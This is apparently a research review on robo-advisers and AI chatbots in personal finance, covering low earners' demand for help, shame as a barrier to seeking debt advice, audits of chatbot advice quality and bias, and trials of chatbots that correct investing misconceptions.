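The largest difference Aristei and Gallo report involves fraud. People who had recently accepted advice to invest in what turned out to be a scam were 20.6 percentage points more likely to use robo-advice. The researchers suggest that victims lose trust in human advisers and turn to software. But people who look for investment advice online may come across more scams, and some victims may have found the scam on a website that claimed to offer automated advice.

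About 30% of the Italians said they had consulted an automated advice platform in the past year, while 5% of New Zealanders used a robo-adviser to manage investments. Many of the 30% may have been thinking of something simpler than a robo-adviser, because the Italian question included people who had only looked for information.

### What people on low incomes ask for

Few surveys focus on low earners. *Promoting Robo-Advisor Adoption among B40 in Malaysia* (Nazmi, Lye and Tay, 2024) reports 217 responses from households in the bottom 40% of Malaysian incomes. Their average intention to use a robo-adviser was 3.69 out of 5, above the midpoint of the scale, while New Zealand's Financially Vulnerable group was well below the midpoint of its scale. Evidently, some people with low incomes are interested. But about two thirds of the Malaysians were in their twenties or younger, and the researchers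 recruited respondents through charities and government agencies, so the sample may not be typical of low earners.

Transparency had the strongest link to people's intention to use a robo-adviser of the factors Nazmi and colleagues examined. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. All eleven transparency statements expressed a preference, such as for a robo-adviser that shows the total cost of the service. Anyone who likes the idea of a robo-adviser will probably agree with these statements and also say they intend to use one. People may also ask for explanations and then not want to read them. In the British debt trial, explanations made the tool less popular.

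Low earners may have more use for help with budgeting than with investing. The American nonprofit Commonwealth surveyed 377 members of a Michigan credit union with household incomes under $80,000 for *Designing Automated Finance for Customers Living on Low to Moderate Incomes* (2022). When they had to choose the one area where a financial app could be most valuable, far more chose budgeting than any other area. About 78% thought it important for an app to budget automatically and recommend how much to spend on non-essentials.

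Even more people (89%) wanted automatic savings deposits to pause depending on the account balance, which would protect them from overdrafts caused by badly timed transfers. But only a third were comfortable letting a financial app see their balance and transactions, and an app needs access to the balance to pause a transfer at the right time. About 48% were interested in an app that would help them save, and 45% in one that used artificial intelligence to do it, so mentioning AI made little difference.

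Commonwealth worked with the credit union and with Otomo, which makes an app of this kind. The income limit was also high enough to include many people who weren't poor, so the survey gives only a rough idea of what people in financial need would choose.

### Are users confident because of the tool?

Ali and colleagues cite surveys in which users of robo-advisers reported greater financial satisfaction and a sense of empowerment, although interview studies have recorded complaints about opaque advice and poor assessments of risk. In Italy, people who trusted online banks and financial technology companies were more likely to use robo-advice.

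These links could arise even if the tools made no one more confident, more trusting or better off. In the New Zealand figures, if each of the 47 robo-adviser users had the average capability score for their group, users would score about 14.0 out of 20 and everyone else about 12.2. Half of that score comes from people's opinions of their own knowledge and ability, so it partly measures financial self-efficacy. The gap could exist simply because confident people are more likely to sign up.

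Piehlmaier, whom Aristei and Gallo cite, warns that using robo-advice can give investors an illusion of knowledge. Customers who lose trust in a service tend to leave, so a survey of current users will miss them.

The direction of the link between robo-advice use and financial well-being varies by country. In New Zealand, users came mostly from a group of high earners, while Italians were more likely to use robo-advice if they were struggling financially. In Italy, money trouble may have led people to look for advice, or bad advice may have led to money trouble. To find out which, researchers would need to measure the same people before and after they had access to a tool, and preferably choose at random who got it.

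### Why people in debt don't ask for help

Interest in robo-advisers is weak evidence about people who are behind on their bills. For the Money and Pensions Service's *The motivations and barriers to seeking debt advice* (2023), two consultancies surveyed 1,003 people in Britain who met the service's criteria for needing debt advice, and interviewed 24. In the survey, 40% didn't have enough money for all their essentials, and 60% had fallen behind on payments in at least three of the previous six months.

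The researchers found two barriers at every stage, from the first missed bill to meeting an adviser. People were embarrassed, often too embarrassed to tell close friends or family, and they found the thought of dealing with their debts overwhelming. One woman said she had no idea how much she owed and didn't want to know yet. People who started getting advice and then stopped most often said they stopped because it was overwhelming.

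Of those surveyed, 52% didn't realise they were in problem debt, so many had no reason to feel ashamed to ask for help. Others called a creditor, agreed a payment plan and felt so relieved that they did nothing more, even when they had other debts to sort out.

Fear of losing control also kept people away from advice. A 63-year-old woman from Manchester expected an adviser to ask why she didn't buy cheaper food. Advisers described clients who left because they would have had to give up access to credit. A 27-year-old man with mental health problems hung up when the questions about dates and spending became too complicated.

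A program that people can use alone could spare them some of the embarrassment, but it wouldn't necessarily make the task less overwhelming. If it begins by asking for every balance and interest rate, the man who hung up on an adviser may close the app.

The researchers also tested two simple ways to encourage people to seek advice. The 1,507 participants, who had money problems but were getting by, followed an imaginary story in which their finances kept getting worse. At six points, they chose what they would do next. One group first saw a "journey map", which described what happens in debt advice and made clear that clients choose their own solutions. Another group first used a "money health checker", which pointed them to suitable help after a few quick questions. A control group got neither.

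By the end of the story, 34.6% of the control group had chosen to seek debt advice, compared with 54.0% of people who saw the map and 49.1% who used the checker. People who saw the map also sought advice earlier. These are large effects, but choosing an option on a screen is much easier than phoning a stranger about unpaid rent, and both aids had just drawn attention to debt advice. Still, the result for the map suggests that telling people they will stay in control may be as useful as giving them a new tool.

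### Whom people tell when they are embarrassed

If people avoid advisers because they fear being judged, they may find it easier to confide in software. Eric So of MIT, with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago, tested this in three experiments, which Vereckey describes in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*.

In one study, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Some read that the cause was outside their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, and others read that it was frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human adviser unless the cause was embarrassing, in which case they preferred AI. People consistently rated human advisers as more competent, even when they preferred AI.

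Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how skilled the advisers were. Either a very embarrassing problem or a very capable AI was enough to make people choose the AI. So and his co-authors conclude that people weigh an adviser's competence against the risk of being judged. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, quotes their argument that this risk can "suppress the very disclosure" that would make advice useful.

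In the third experiment, people wrote about embarrassing financial or technical problems of their own and received more money for disclosing more. They justified their behaviour in 33% of the accounts addressed to a human and 15% of those addressed to an AI. The lower rate suggests that people feared judgment less when writing to an AI, but a justification can contain information an adviser needs. For example, someone who explains that they used a credit card for food after losing shifts at work also reveals that their income has fallen.

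In the first experiment, debt from medical bills didn't embarrass people enough to make them turn to AI. Yet several of the poorest Norwegians described earlier felt ashamed of debts caused by illness and low pay. Real debtors may therefore feel embarrassed in situations that the experiment treated as blameless, and so find AI more attractive than the results suggest.

People may see an advantage in human advisers partly because of how those advisers write. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum, keeping the recommendation the same. People preferred the planner's style even when they weren't told who had supposedly written the advice. In similar research, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that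 people thought the AI style more likely than the planner's to mislead somebody with limited financial knowledge, by a fairly small 0.30 standard deviations. Kapadia and colleagues had few such people in their sample, whose average score on a three-question financial literacy quiz was 2.66.

*Overcoming the Stigma Barrier* (2024) describes several online experiments and a field experiment on seeking information about stigmatised problems. People generally preferred human experts to chatbots, but less so when the problem carried a stigma. The researchers attributed this to concern about anonymity (whether anyone would know who was asking) rather than privacy (what happens to the information afterwards).

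Anonymity may be hard to preserve in a financial tool. Someone can ask a chatbot how to deal with "a friend's" gambling debts without giving a name. Once they link a bank account, the tool has their spending records and probably their name. Those records would make the advice more accurate, but the person may be less willing to ask without anonymity.

Some health research contradicts the idea that people feel less judged by software. *Judgmental Bot* (Raimi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on mental health screening in which people thought a text chatbot was more judgmental than a human professional, even though the exchanges were identical. This made them less willing to use the service, disclose information or follow its recommendations. Participants felt that the chatbot had rushed to judgment without understanding them.

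People may expect software not to judge them and then change their minds when its replies seem hasty. That would explain why the two sets of results differ, since So and his co-authors mostly asked people to choose an adviser before any conversation. The results may also differ because mental health and money are different subjects. Emotions other than shame matter too. The University of Kansas' *Study finds people prefer AI chatbots when discussing embarrassing health info* reports that angry people still preferred a human, and someone wrongly charged by a lender may be both angry and ashamed.

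### Less stigma and less felt control

Debt collection is a harder test because the other party wants money. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) asked 3,514 people, most of them in eleven European countries, to read the script of a phone call about an unpaid €89.99 bill for headphones. A random half read a call with a human representative, and the other half read a call with an AI voice assistant. Both calls ended with an agreement to pay about €20 a month.

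In the researchers' model, 19% of people who read the human version felt judged or uncomfortable, compared with 11% of those who read the AI version. But the human seemed more empathetic (79% compared with 75%) and fairer (90% compared with 87%), while trust in the information was about the same. The AI reduced stigma by about 0.3 standard deviations and perceived empathy by about 0.1.

The study also measured how much control people felt they had, which most research on automated advice leaves out. People rated whether they had full control over the repayment process and were free to choose a solution. Readers of the human version had about 21% greater odds of giving a higher rating. They also had about 36% greater odds of saying that the call would encourage them to seek a solution earlier next time. Willingness to pay didn't differ between the versions.

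Differences between the scripts could explain much of this. Only the human told the debtor that it would have been better to get in touch sooner, which could easily make someone feel judged. The human also asked how much the debtor could afford each month, whereas the AI presented a finished plan to accept. The debtor waited on hold for ten minutes to reach the human and ten seconds to reach the AI. A polite human might have caused less stigma, and an AI that asked what the debtor could afford might have left them feeling more in control.

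The participants were also imagining a small debt, and they didn't need any experience of debt collection to take part. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a German debt collection company. However, the findings on control and empathy don't favour AI, so the company's interests are less likely to have shaped the results.

### A first step or a way to avoid help

An AI tool that seems not to judge may prompt some embarrassed people to seek help when they otherwise wouldn't. For someone who has told nobody about their debts, typing the total into a chatbot may be progress, and the chatbot might tell them to pay the rent before the credit card.

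In the British interviews, a single payment plan convinced people that they had solved the problem, and their relief ended the search for help. A clear answer from a chatbot could have the same effect. Human debt advisers told the researchers that clients felt huge relief after the first session, especially when the adviser had taken steps to stop creditors from contacting them. Advisers can also negotiate with creditors and arrange formal solutions such as a debt relief order. A chatbot can draft a letter, but unless the user authorises it to act for them, they still have to send the letter and deal with the reply.

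A chatbot could raise or lower the number of people who reach a debt adviser. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 people in serious debt would contact an adviser without prompting. A chatbot attracts 200 of the other 700, and a quarter of those, or 50 people, go on to contact an adviser. If the chatbot also convinces more than 50 of the original 300, about one in six, that they don't need an adviser, fewer people reach one than before. The studies of shame measured whom people preferred to tell, and none counted how many people later contacted an adviser or gave up the idea.

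The Italian survey offers weak evidence that automated advice doesn't replace human advice. Among people who had recently bought a financial product, robo-advice users were 10.8 percentage points more likely to have relied on an independent human adviser, and 5.8 points less likely to have relied on staff at a bank or other provider. But people buying financial products usually have money to spare, and those who like advice may seek it from several sources.

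A safer design might follow the money health checker, whose purpose was to direct people to help. A chatbot could ask a few questions and offer to put the user in touch with a free debt adviser. With permission, it could also pass on a summary so that an embarrassed person didn't have to tell the story again. But in Vereckey's article, So warns that AI loses its appeal if people worry that a human will eventually see what they disclosed. The user would need to know before typing anything that nobody else will see it unless they agree.

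## Audits and simulations of the advice that chatbots give

People who confide in a chatbot about money also need good advice from it. The Korean pension experiment measured how people react to a chatbot's recommendations, but it showed each person one of two fixed portfolios. Real users type their own questions, which may leave out much of what an adviser would want to know. Researchers have since tested chatbots with questions written by ordinary people and with invented clients who differ in only one respect.

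### A simulated lifetime of advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen to people who asked a chatbot about money every year and followed its advice exactly. They recruited 1,000 American adults online, and 952 gave usable answers. Each person wrote three prompts that described their finances, asked how much to spend over the next year and asked how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only a third included a dollar amount.

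The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year of each life, the simulation went through five steps:

1. It recorded the person's situation. In one example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 ($62,223 after tax) and has $24,380 saved.
2. It randomly picked prompts by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. Here the respondent was a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings.
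3. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model when the researchers ran the analysis, replied in 200 words or fewer. It suggested an emergency fund covering three to six months of essentials, investing perhaps 15–25% of pay, and putting $300 to $600 a month into a "fun" account.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned this advice into amounts. The person would spend $44,378, put $5,400 into safe assets and put $12,445 into diversified share funds.
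5. The simulation drew pay changes, possible job losses and investment returns at random, based on American data. The 26-year-old got a raise to $73,016 and began the next year with more savings.

GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier years, so each year's advice depended only on the new prompt. The researchers compared the results with their respondents' real finances and with life cycle theory, under which people should build a reserve and save while earning, then draw on those savings in retirement. The model of Wealthfront's customers described earlier is also based on this theory.

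### Where the advice matched the theory

In every age group, more than 20% of the survey respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, whereas nearly all the simulated people eventually owned some, mostly through diversified funds. The simulated people reduced the proportion they held in shares after about age 45.

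GPT-5.2 also raised subjects that people hadn't asked about. Only 6% of respondents mentioned ready cash, such as an emergency fund, but 84% of the replies did. This could be particularly useful to people with low financial literacy, who may not know what to ask.

However, these results assume that people follow the advice perfectly for decades, and the Korean participants followed theirs only about halfway. When the researchers applied one round of advice to the respondents' real finances, share ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and many people still had less than $10,000.

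The advice was worst after a job loss. Income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even when the person had enough savings to avoid it. In the life cycle model, spending barely falls, because people use the savings they built up for this purpose. Someone without savings may have to cut back, and would need other help, such as benefits or an agreement to delay payments.

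GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb. Nearly a third of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of its recommended withdrawals in retirement were 4% of savings or less. It recommended saving so much that the life cycle model could match the advice only if people were assumed to value spending next year more than spending now. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that high targets might make sense if people tend to fall short of them, but high targets could also discourage people who already struggle to save.

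Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice, so these faults weren't peculiar to one model.

### What a structured prompt improved

The researchers also wrote their own prompt, in which they listed the person's age, job status, income and savings, stated what to assume about investment returns, taxes and Social Security, and told the chatbot to act as a professional adviser trained in life cycle planning. With this prompt, recommended spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, retirees used more of their savings, and fewer recommendations were round numbers. The chatbot still seldom told people to rebalance their portfolios, although automated portfolio managers rebalance routinely.

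The improvement probably came from the planning instructions and the stated assumptions more than from the fuller figures. When the researchers added all of a person's figures to the ordinary prompts and asked for amounts directly, the recommended cut after a job loss hardly changed. Few users would think to include such instructions and assumptions. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, quotes Choukhmane as saying that "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is". A provider could add the instructions itself, so that users wouldn't need to know about them.

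### Gaps by literacy, experience and gender

Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation using prompts from one group of respondents at a time to see which groups would get better advice. The simulated people had the same job losses, pay changes and investment returns each time, so any difference between groups came from the prompts and the replies to them.

| Prompts written by | Wealth at 60 | Savings built up, ignoring investment gains | Average share of wealth in equities |
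|---|---|---|---|
| Less financially literate people, compared with more literate | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Slightly higher | 1.64 points lower |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | 4.32% lower | Little different |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Almost the same | 2.94 points lower |

The less literate group included anyone who missed at least one of five quiz questions. In the British debt trial, which also used a five-question quiz, 83% of participants would have been in this group. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about people who know almost nothing about finance, for whom the gap could be larger.

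Lower wealth at 60 doesn't prove that the advice was worse. Less literate people ended up with less because the chatbot recommended fewer shares, but this also exposed them to less risk, which might suit someone with a small reserve. People who had never used AI for financial advice ended up with less because the chatbot recommended saving less, which left them more to spend before 60. Saving a little less could have been an improvement, since GPT-5.2 tended to recommend too much saving by the theory's standards.

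For gender, the researchers tested whether the gap came from what people wrote or from how the model responded. They took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some prompts by women therefore carried a man's label, and the reverse. Comparing people of similar age, income and employment status, they estimated:

change in share held in diversified equities = −0.96 × (a woman wrote the prompt) − 0.54 × (the label said "woman")

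Both effects are in percentage points, and each term counts only if the statement in brackets is true. A prompt written by a woman and labeled as a woman's led to a recommendation 1.50 points lower than one written by a man and labeled as a man's. About two thirds of this difference came from what women and men wrote. Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and safe places to keep money. The other third came from the model answering identical questions differently depending on the label.

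This split describes the portfolio recommended in a single year. Vereckey applies it to the wealth gap, but Choukhmane and colleagues caution that it doesn't divide up the wealth gap at age 60. The label's effect is also far too small for any one user to notice. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended equity share typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation), about twelve times the label's effect.

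The researchers didn't run a similar test for financial literacy. GPT-5.2 had no access to quiz scores, so the literacy gap must have come from something in the prompts. People with low financial literacy may have asked about different things, or the model may have responded differently to vague wording and spelling mistakes. Rewriting the same questions in plainer or more expert language could show whether wording alone changes the advice. If it does, people with low financial literacy would be getting worse answers to the same questions.

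### Debt, housing and insurance

The simulation covered only spending, saving and investing. It left out managing credit, housing and insurance, which are often the most urgent matters for people in financial need. Nobody in the simulation could borrow, even though "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the prompts, so a question about credit card debt could be assigned to a simulated person who had none. Having no debts probably also made it easier to save $10,000 by age 30. The survey also had too few people with the lowest incomes.

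Many real users have debts. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes a survey by the data firm J.D. Power in which "overextended" people were the largest group using AI for financial advice. They tended to be slightly over budget with some debt, and they asked about things like how to stretch their money.

One man interviewed for the article asked a chatbot whether to put more money towards his debt or into a Roth IRA, a tax-favoured retirement account. The chatbot suggested the retirement account, and he followed the advice. That could be a good choice if the interest rate on his debt is 3%, but a poor one if it is 24%. He said the chatbot's reassurance calmed his anxiety about money, which is a benefit, but bad advice might have reassured him just as much.

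### Small tests on debt, benefits and repossession

Audits of how chatbots handle debt, benefits and arrears are scarce. In 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common questions about money. Paying off debt was one of the three topics on which the tools scored highest, which fits ChatGPT's sensible answer to the Bankrate journalist about credit cards. But when the testers asked how to get a council tax reduction, ChatGPT linked to a discussion on Reddit. It also invented a savings product and directed people to a pensions advice service that no longer exists.

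Average marks for accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Experts marked each answer out of 20, so these percentages are not the share of answers that were correct. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests with search switched on gave different results. In an earlier test, Which? asked six tools 40 questions on a wider range of consumer subjects and also found inaccurate and risky advice.

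The British government's own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, draws only on official guidance, not on sites such as Reddit. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (Tax Adviser, 2026) describes tests of it by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group. The chatbot correctly explained whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest had to file a tax return. But when asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to repay their winter fuel payment, a benefit for older people, it said they wouldn't. The correct answer depends on total taxable income, so a pensioner who also receives rent could owe money. The chatbot later linked to the right guidance, but a user might stop reading after the first sentence. Government testing reportedly found about 90% of answers accurate, while the group's smaller set of tax questions suggested a lower rate.

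*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing advice for people in serious arrears. It turned 65 American court cases into conversations with 23 models. The cases came from five areas of law, including bankruptcy and foreclosure (when a lender takes and sells a home after missed payments). It mainly tested whether the chatbots gave advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and 58.4% of replies did. That figure doesn't show whether the advice was good.

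A foreclosure attorney read ten of the conversations to judge their quality. When users asked how to stop the sale of their home, the chatbots suggested ways to halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney thought the chatbots should first have found out about the homeowner's finances and whether alternatives to foreclosure were available. A delay might help if it gave the homeowner time to sell for a better price, but otherwise it might only postpone the loss. These faults appeared in conversations with recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but ten conversations based on two cases are too few to tell how common they are.

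The attorneys who reviewed conversations in the study also criticised chatbots for giving users instructions instead of explaining the options. One called a chatbot's step-by-step advice "[w]orrying in its certainty". Such instructions could make a frightened homeowner feel more capable while taking away a decision that a lawyer would have to leave to the client.

Most replies recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation, but these recommendations became less common as conversations continued. For the typical model, the rate fell by 12.6 percentage points between the first and second replies. Escher and colleagues also report that newer models refer people less often, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). A user who needs a human debt adviser may not reach one if the chatbot mentions this option only at the start.

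### Same question, different answer

A chatbot can also give different advice when asked about the same client again, which a single conversation can't reveal. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 by giving each model the same 1,000 invented clients five times. For each client, the models had to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. Each model made the same choice all five times for 83% to 92% of clients, and none switched between the safest and riskiest portfolios for the same client.

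The models agreed less with each other. All three recommended the same portfolio for 72.9% of clients. GPT 5.5 and Gemini recommended less risk when a client was saving for a child's education than for retirement, while Claude recommended more.

These prompts supplied every relevant fact in a standard format, which probably made the chatbots' answers more consistent than they would be for ordinary users. People also answer questions about themselves inconsistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined a survey that asked 3,712 Americans in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The survey offered four answers, and 41% of people chose a different one the second time.

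The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer about risk. This moved the recommended share in stocks by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, while repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A developer who tested a chatbot by repeating a prompt would think it stable, even though a user who answered the risk question differently on a bad day could get a very different portfolio.

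Some change in the advice is reasonable, because the answer does carry information about what a person wants. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much weight it deserves:

weight = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income can predict. If someone's circumstances suggest a risk tolerance of 2 on the four-level scale but they answer 3, the best estimate is about 2.33. A chatbot that normally recommends 27 percentage points more in stocks for each level should then add only about 9 points to what it would recommend at level 2.

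This calculation treats changes in people's answers as error, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and may have changed some people's minds. The recommendations changed by a similar amount in European data, where people answered six months apart with no crisis in between. The study can't show which portfolio was right for anyone, and it excluded households with less than $5,000 in financial assets.

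The researchers tried several ways to steady the advice. Telling the models that the risk answer was unreliable helped some of them, but the models then overrode clients who had said they wouldn't take any risk, giving them 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking one clarifying question worked better, and it let clients fix a mistake while keeping control of the decision. In a scripted test, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when clients corrected their earlier answer. When clients confirmed that they had changed their minds, the models still adjusted the portfolio.

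### Same finances, different person

Other audits keep the finances fixed and vary who is asking. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a study in the Journal of Financial Planning that gave seven chatbots three cases, changing only the person's race and gender. In one, a 30-year-old with a spouse, two children and no mortgage asked how much to keep in emergency savings. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger reserves for women and African Americans. Claude recommended $37,500 regardless of race or gender, about $10,000 more than the average of the others. All seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement.

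The household in the emergency savings case earned $100,000, so the results may not apply to someone choosing between saving and paying an electricity bill. Differences between single answers are also hard to interpret without knowing how much a chatbot's answers vary when the same question is repeated. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated a prompt, GPT-5.2's advice on annual spending typically varied by about $3,200.

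*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* dealt with this by repeating every case. Claude gave women slightly riskier portfolios than men with the same finances, whereas GPT-5.2 did the opposite in the labelling experiment. GPT 5.5 and Gemini showed no detectable gender effect. Gemini gave slightly more cautious portfolios to Black, Hispanic and Asian clients than to white ones. For one borderline client, its estimated chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio was 37% if he was white and 27% to 29% otherwise. The ethnicity effect was only just statistically significant, and the study couldn't establish that Gemini differed from the other two models in this respect. When Choukhmane and colleagues added racial labels to prompts, GPT-5.2's advice hardly changed.

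The largest gaps are in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026), which contains 31,734 replies to invented people who varied by gender, caste, education, employment, age and place. All the replies came from GPT-4o, one of the old models in the Korean pension experiment, so the results may not apply to current chatbots. The model had to give advice and estimate each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following it. On average, its estimates were 60.1% higher for men than for women before the advice and 46.8% higher after it.

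These are guesses about imaginary people, so they don't measure how much anyone would gain. A few very large guesses also inflate the averages. The median man had only 8% more than the median woman before the advice and 20% more after it. People from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes also got lower estimates than people in the official "General" category. The text of the advice more often steered women towards saving and community groups, and men towards investing and starting businesses. A second AI model judged the text, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of 200 judgements.

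When the prompts named a person's district, the average gender gap after advice shrank to 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relied less on gender when the prompt said where someone lived. Much of the drop could instead be due to age, because the people in the district set were all 25, while those in the original set were aged 18 to 70, and the gaps were much larger at older ages. Testing Mahajan's explanation would require adding districts to prompts about people of the same ages as in the original set.

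### When different advice is fair

Two people with the same income may need different advice. For example, a gig worker whose pay varies from week to week has good reason to keep a larger reserve than a salaried employee. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* therefore divides clients' characteristics into those that should affect a portfolio (risk tolerance, time horizon, goals and income), those that may matter (age, family and employment) and those that shouldn't matter once the rest is known (gender and ethnicity).

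Choukhmane is more accepting of advice that differs by gender, arguing in Vereckey's article that some differences are desirable because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. The disagreement is partly about what a chatbot should do when it lacks facts about the individual. Women live longer on average, so a chatbot might reasonably raise the possibility of a longer retirement with a woman who hasn't mentioned her health. But a longer retirement is a reason to save more, and arguably to hold more shares for longer, so it doesn't readily explain why GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to women.

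The case for larger emergency funds is similar. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers behind the seven-chatbot study, suggested to Peat that the advice may reflect an assumption that a man from a minority would take longer to find another job. Discrimination could make that true on average, and a larger reserve would then be useful. But someone with credit card debt might do better to pay that off first. A chatbot could ask about job security and debts, then explain why it recommends a larger reserve. If it changes the amount because of race without asking or explaining, the advice is biased even if the assumption is right for the group as a whole, and the user can't correct it if it's wrong for them.

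Advice that differs because of what people write can also be unfair. Someone who asks for a safe place to keep next month's rent should get different advice from someone who asks how to invest for 30 years. But suppose two people have the same savings and plans, and only one knows to ask about index funds. If the chatbot explains the funds only to that person, it has tailored its advice to a gap in knowledge that it could have helped to fill.

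## Trials of conversations between people and chatbots about money

Testing whether a chatbot can fill a gap in someone's knowledge requires comparing people who have talked to it with people who haven't. Several trials did this in 2026. One measured what people believed, another how they spent money, and a third whether they took on a bureaucratic task by themselves.

### Talking people out of a mistaken belief

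In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) ran three preregistered studies with Americans aged 25 to 65 who worked full time. Participants rated ten statements about investing from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), without knowing that all ten were misconceptions. One was that real estate is always a safe investment, and another was that trading costs nothing if there is no commission. Each person then explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest.

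That explanation started a conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, one of the older models in the Korean pension experiment. The researchers gave the chatbot finance professors' reasoning and told it to persuade the person of the opposite view. It had to use simple language, keep its first reply to four or five sentences and refer to the person's reasons. Someone who trusted property because their parents' house had tripled in value might get a reply about that house.

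In the first study, 239 people also discussed an opinion with no right answer, such as whether cats are better pets than dogs. Their agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than their agreement with the opinion. Part of that gap arose because people initially held some beliefs more strongly than others. The adjusted gap is 18 points for someone who started at zero, but the same equation gives only about 11 points for someone who started at 54, a typical rating.

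The second study is more convincing because it included people who had no conversation. Ross and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups.

| What people did | People analysed | Agreement with the misconception, relative to the unrelated task | Belief grew stronger by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task (defining financial terms) | 188 | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their reasons for the belief | 191 | No detectable difference | 19.6% |
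| Discussed it with a neutral chatbot | 198 | No detectable difference | 27.6% |
| Discussed it with a chatbot told to persuade them | 144 | 49 points lower | 8.3% |

According to the study's equation, someone who began at 56, the average, would end at about −3 after talking to the persuasive chatbot. People stopped believing the misconception but didn't firmly reject it. That may be enough to stop someone from putting all their savings into one company's shares, but they may still not know what to buy instead.

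The researchers excluded nearly a quarter of the persuasion group, mostly for sending fewer than three relevant messages, and hardly anyone from the other groups. Those who stopped replying may have disliked being contradicted. But even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone excluded, the average effect would be about 37 points.

How long the change lasts is less certain. Ten days after the first study, 114 of 278 people completed a follow-up, and their belief in the misconception was still weaker than before the conversation. They were similar in age, income, education and self-rated financial literacy to the people who didn't return. However, the follow-up had no untreated comparison group. In the second study, even people who did the unrelated task lowered their ratings by about 10 points, probably because someone who gives an extreme rating once tends to give a milder one the next time.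 Some of the change seen at the follow-up could have the same cause.

Ross and colleagues didn't observe what people did with their money, report effects by income, or measure whether people felt more capable of managing money or more in control of it. The misconceptions were all about investing, so giving one up would make little immediate difference to somebody with an overdraft and no savings.

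### When the chatbot stays neutral

More people came away with a stronger misconception after talking to the neutral chatbot than after writing down their own reasons. Ross and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can make a belief seem reasonable by discussing it without challenging it. When they had GPT-4o rate each misconception five times, its ratings were inconsistent, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions. They warn that chatbots offered for general "financial wellness" may make misconceptions worse.

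The experiment supports a narrower warning, because the researchers had told this chatbot to stay neutral and not to change the person's mind, whereas an ordinary assistant can disagree. They also write that only the persuasive chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so the two chatbots differed in more than their purpose.

Records from one investment platform suggest that a general-purpose assistant can improve investors' choices. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied American investors whose platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. After adopting it, investors shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual stocks toward index funds. On average, they lost 0.43 percentage points less in expected return to poor diversification, and those with less diversified portfolios lost 1.01 points less.

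This wasn't a randomised trial, so people may have adopted the assistant just when they had decided to sort out their investments, as with the robo-advisers' customers. For someone with $500, 0.43% is only about $2 a year.

### How simple a reply should be

In their third study, Ross and colleagues asked people to rate their own financial sophistication on a seven-level scale, then varied the level of the chatbot's replies. At the lowest level, the chatbot could use only words a middle-school pupil would understand, which ruled out "stocks" and "investment". At the highest, it used graduate-level finance, such as the mathematics of options. The researchers analysed results from 289 people, who received replies either at their own level or at least three levels above or below it.

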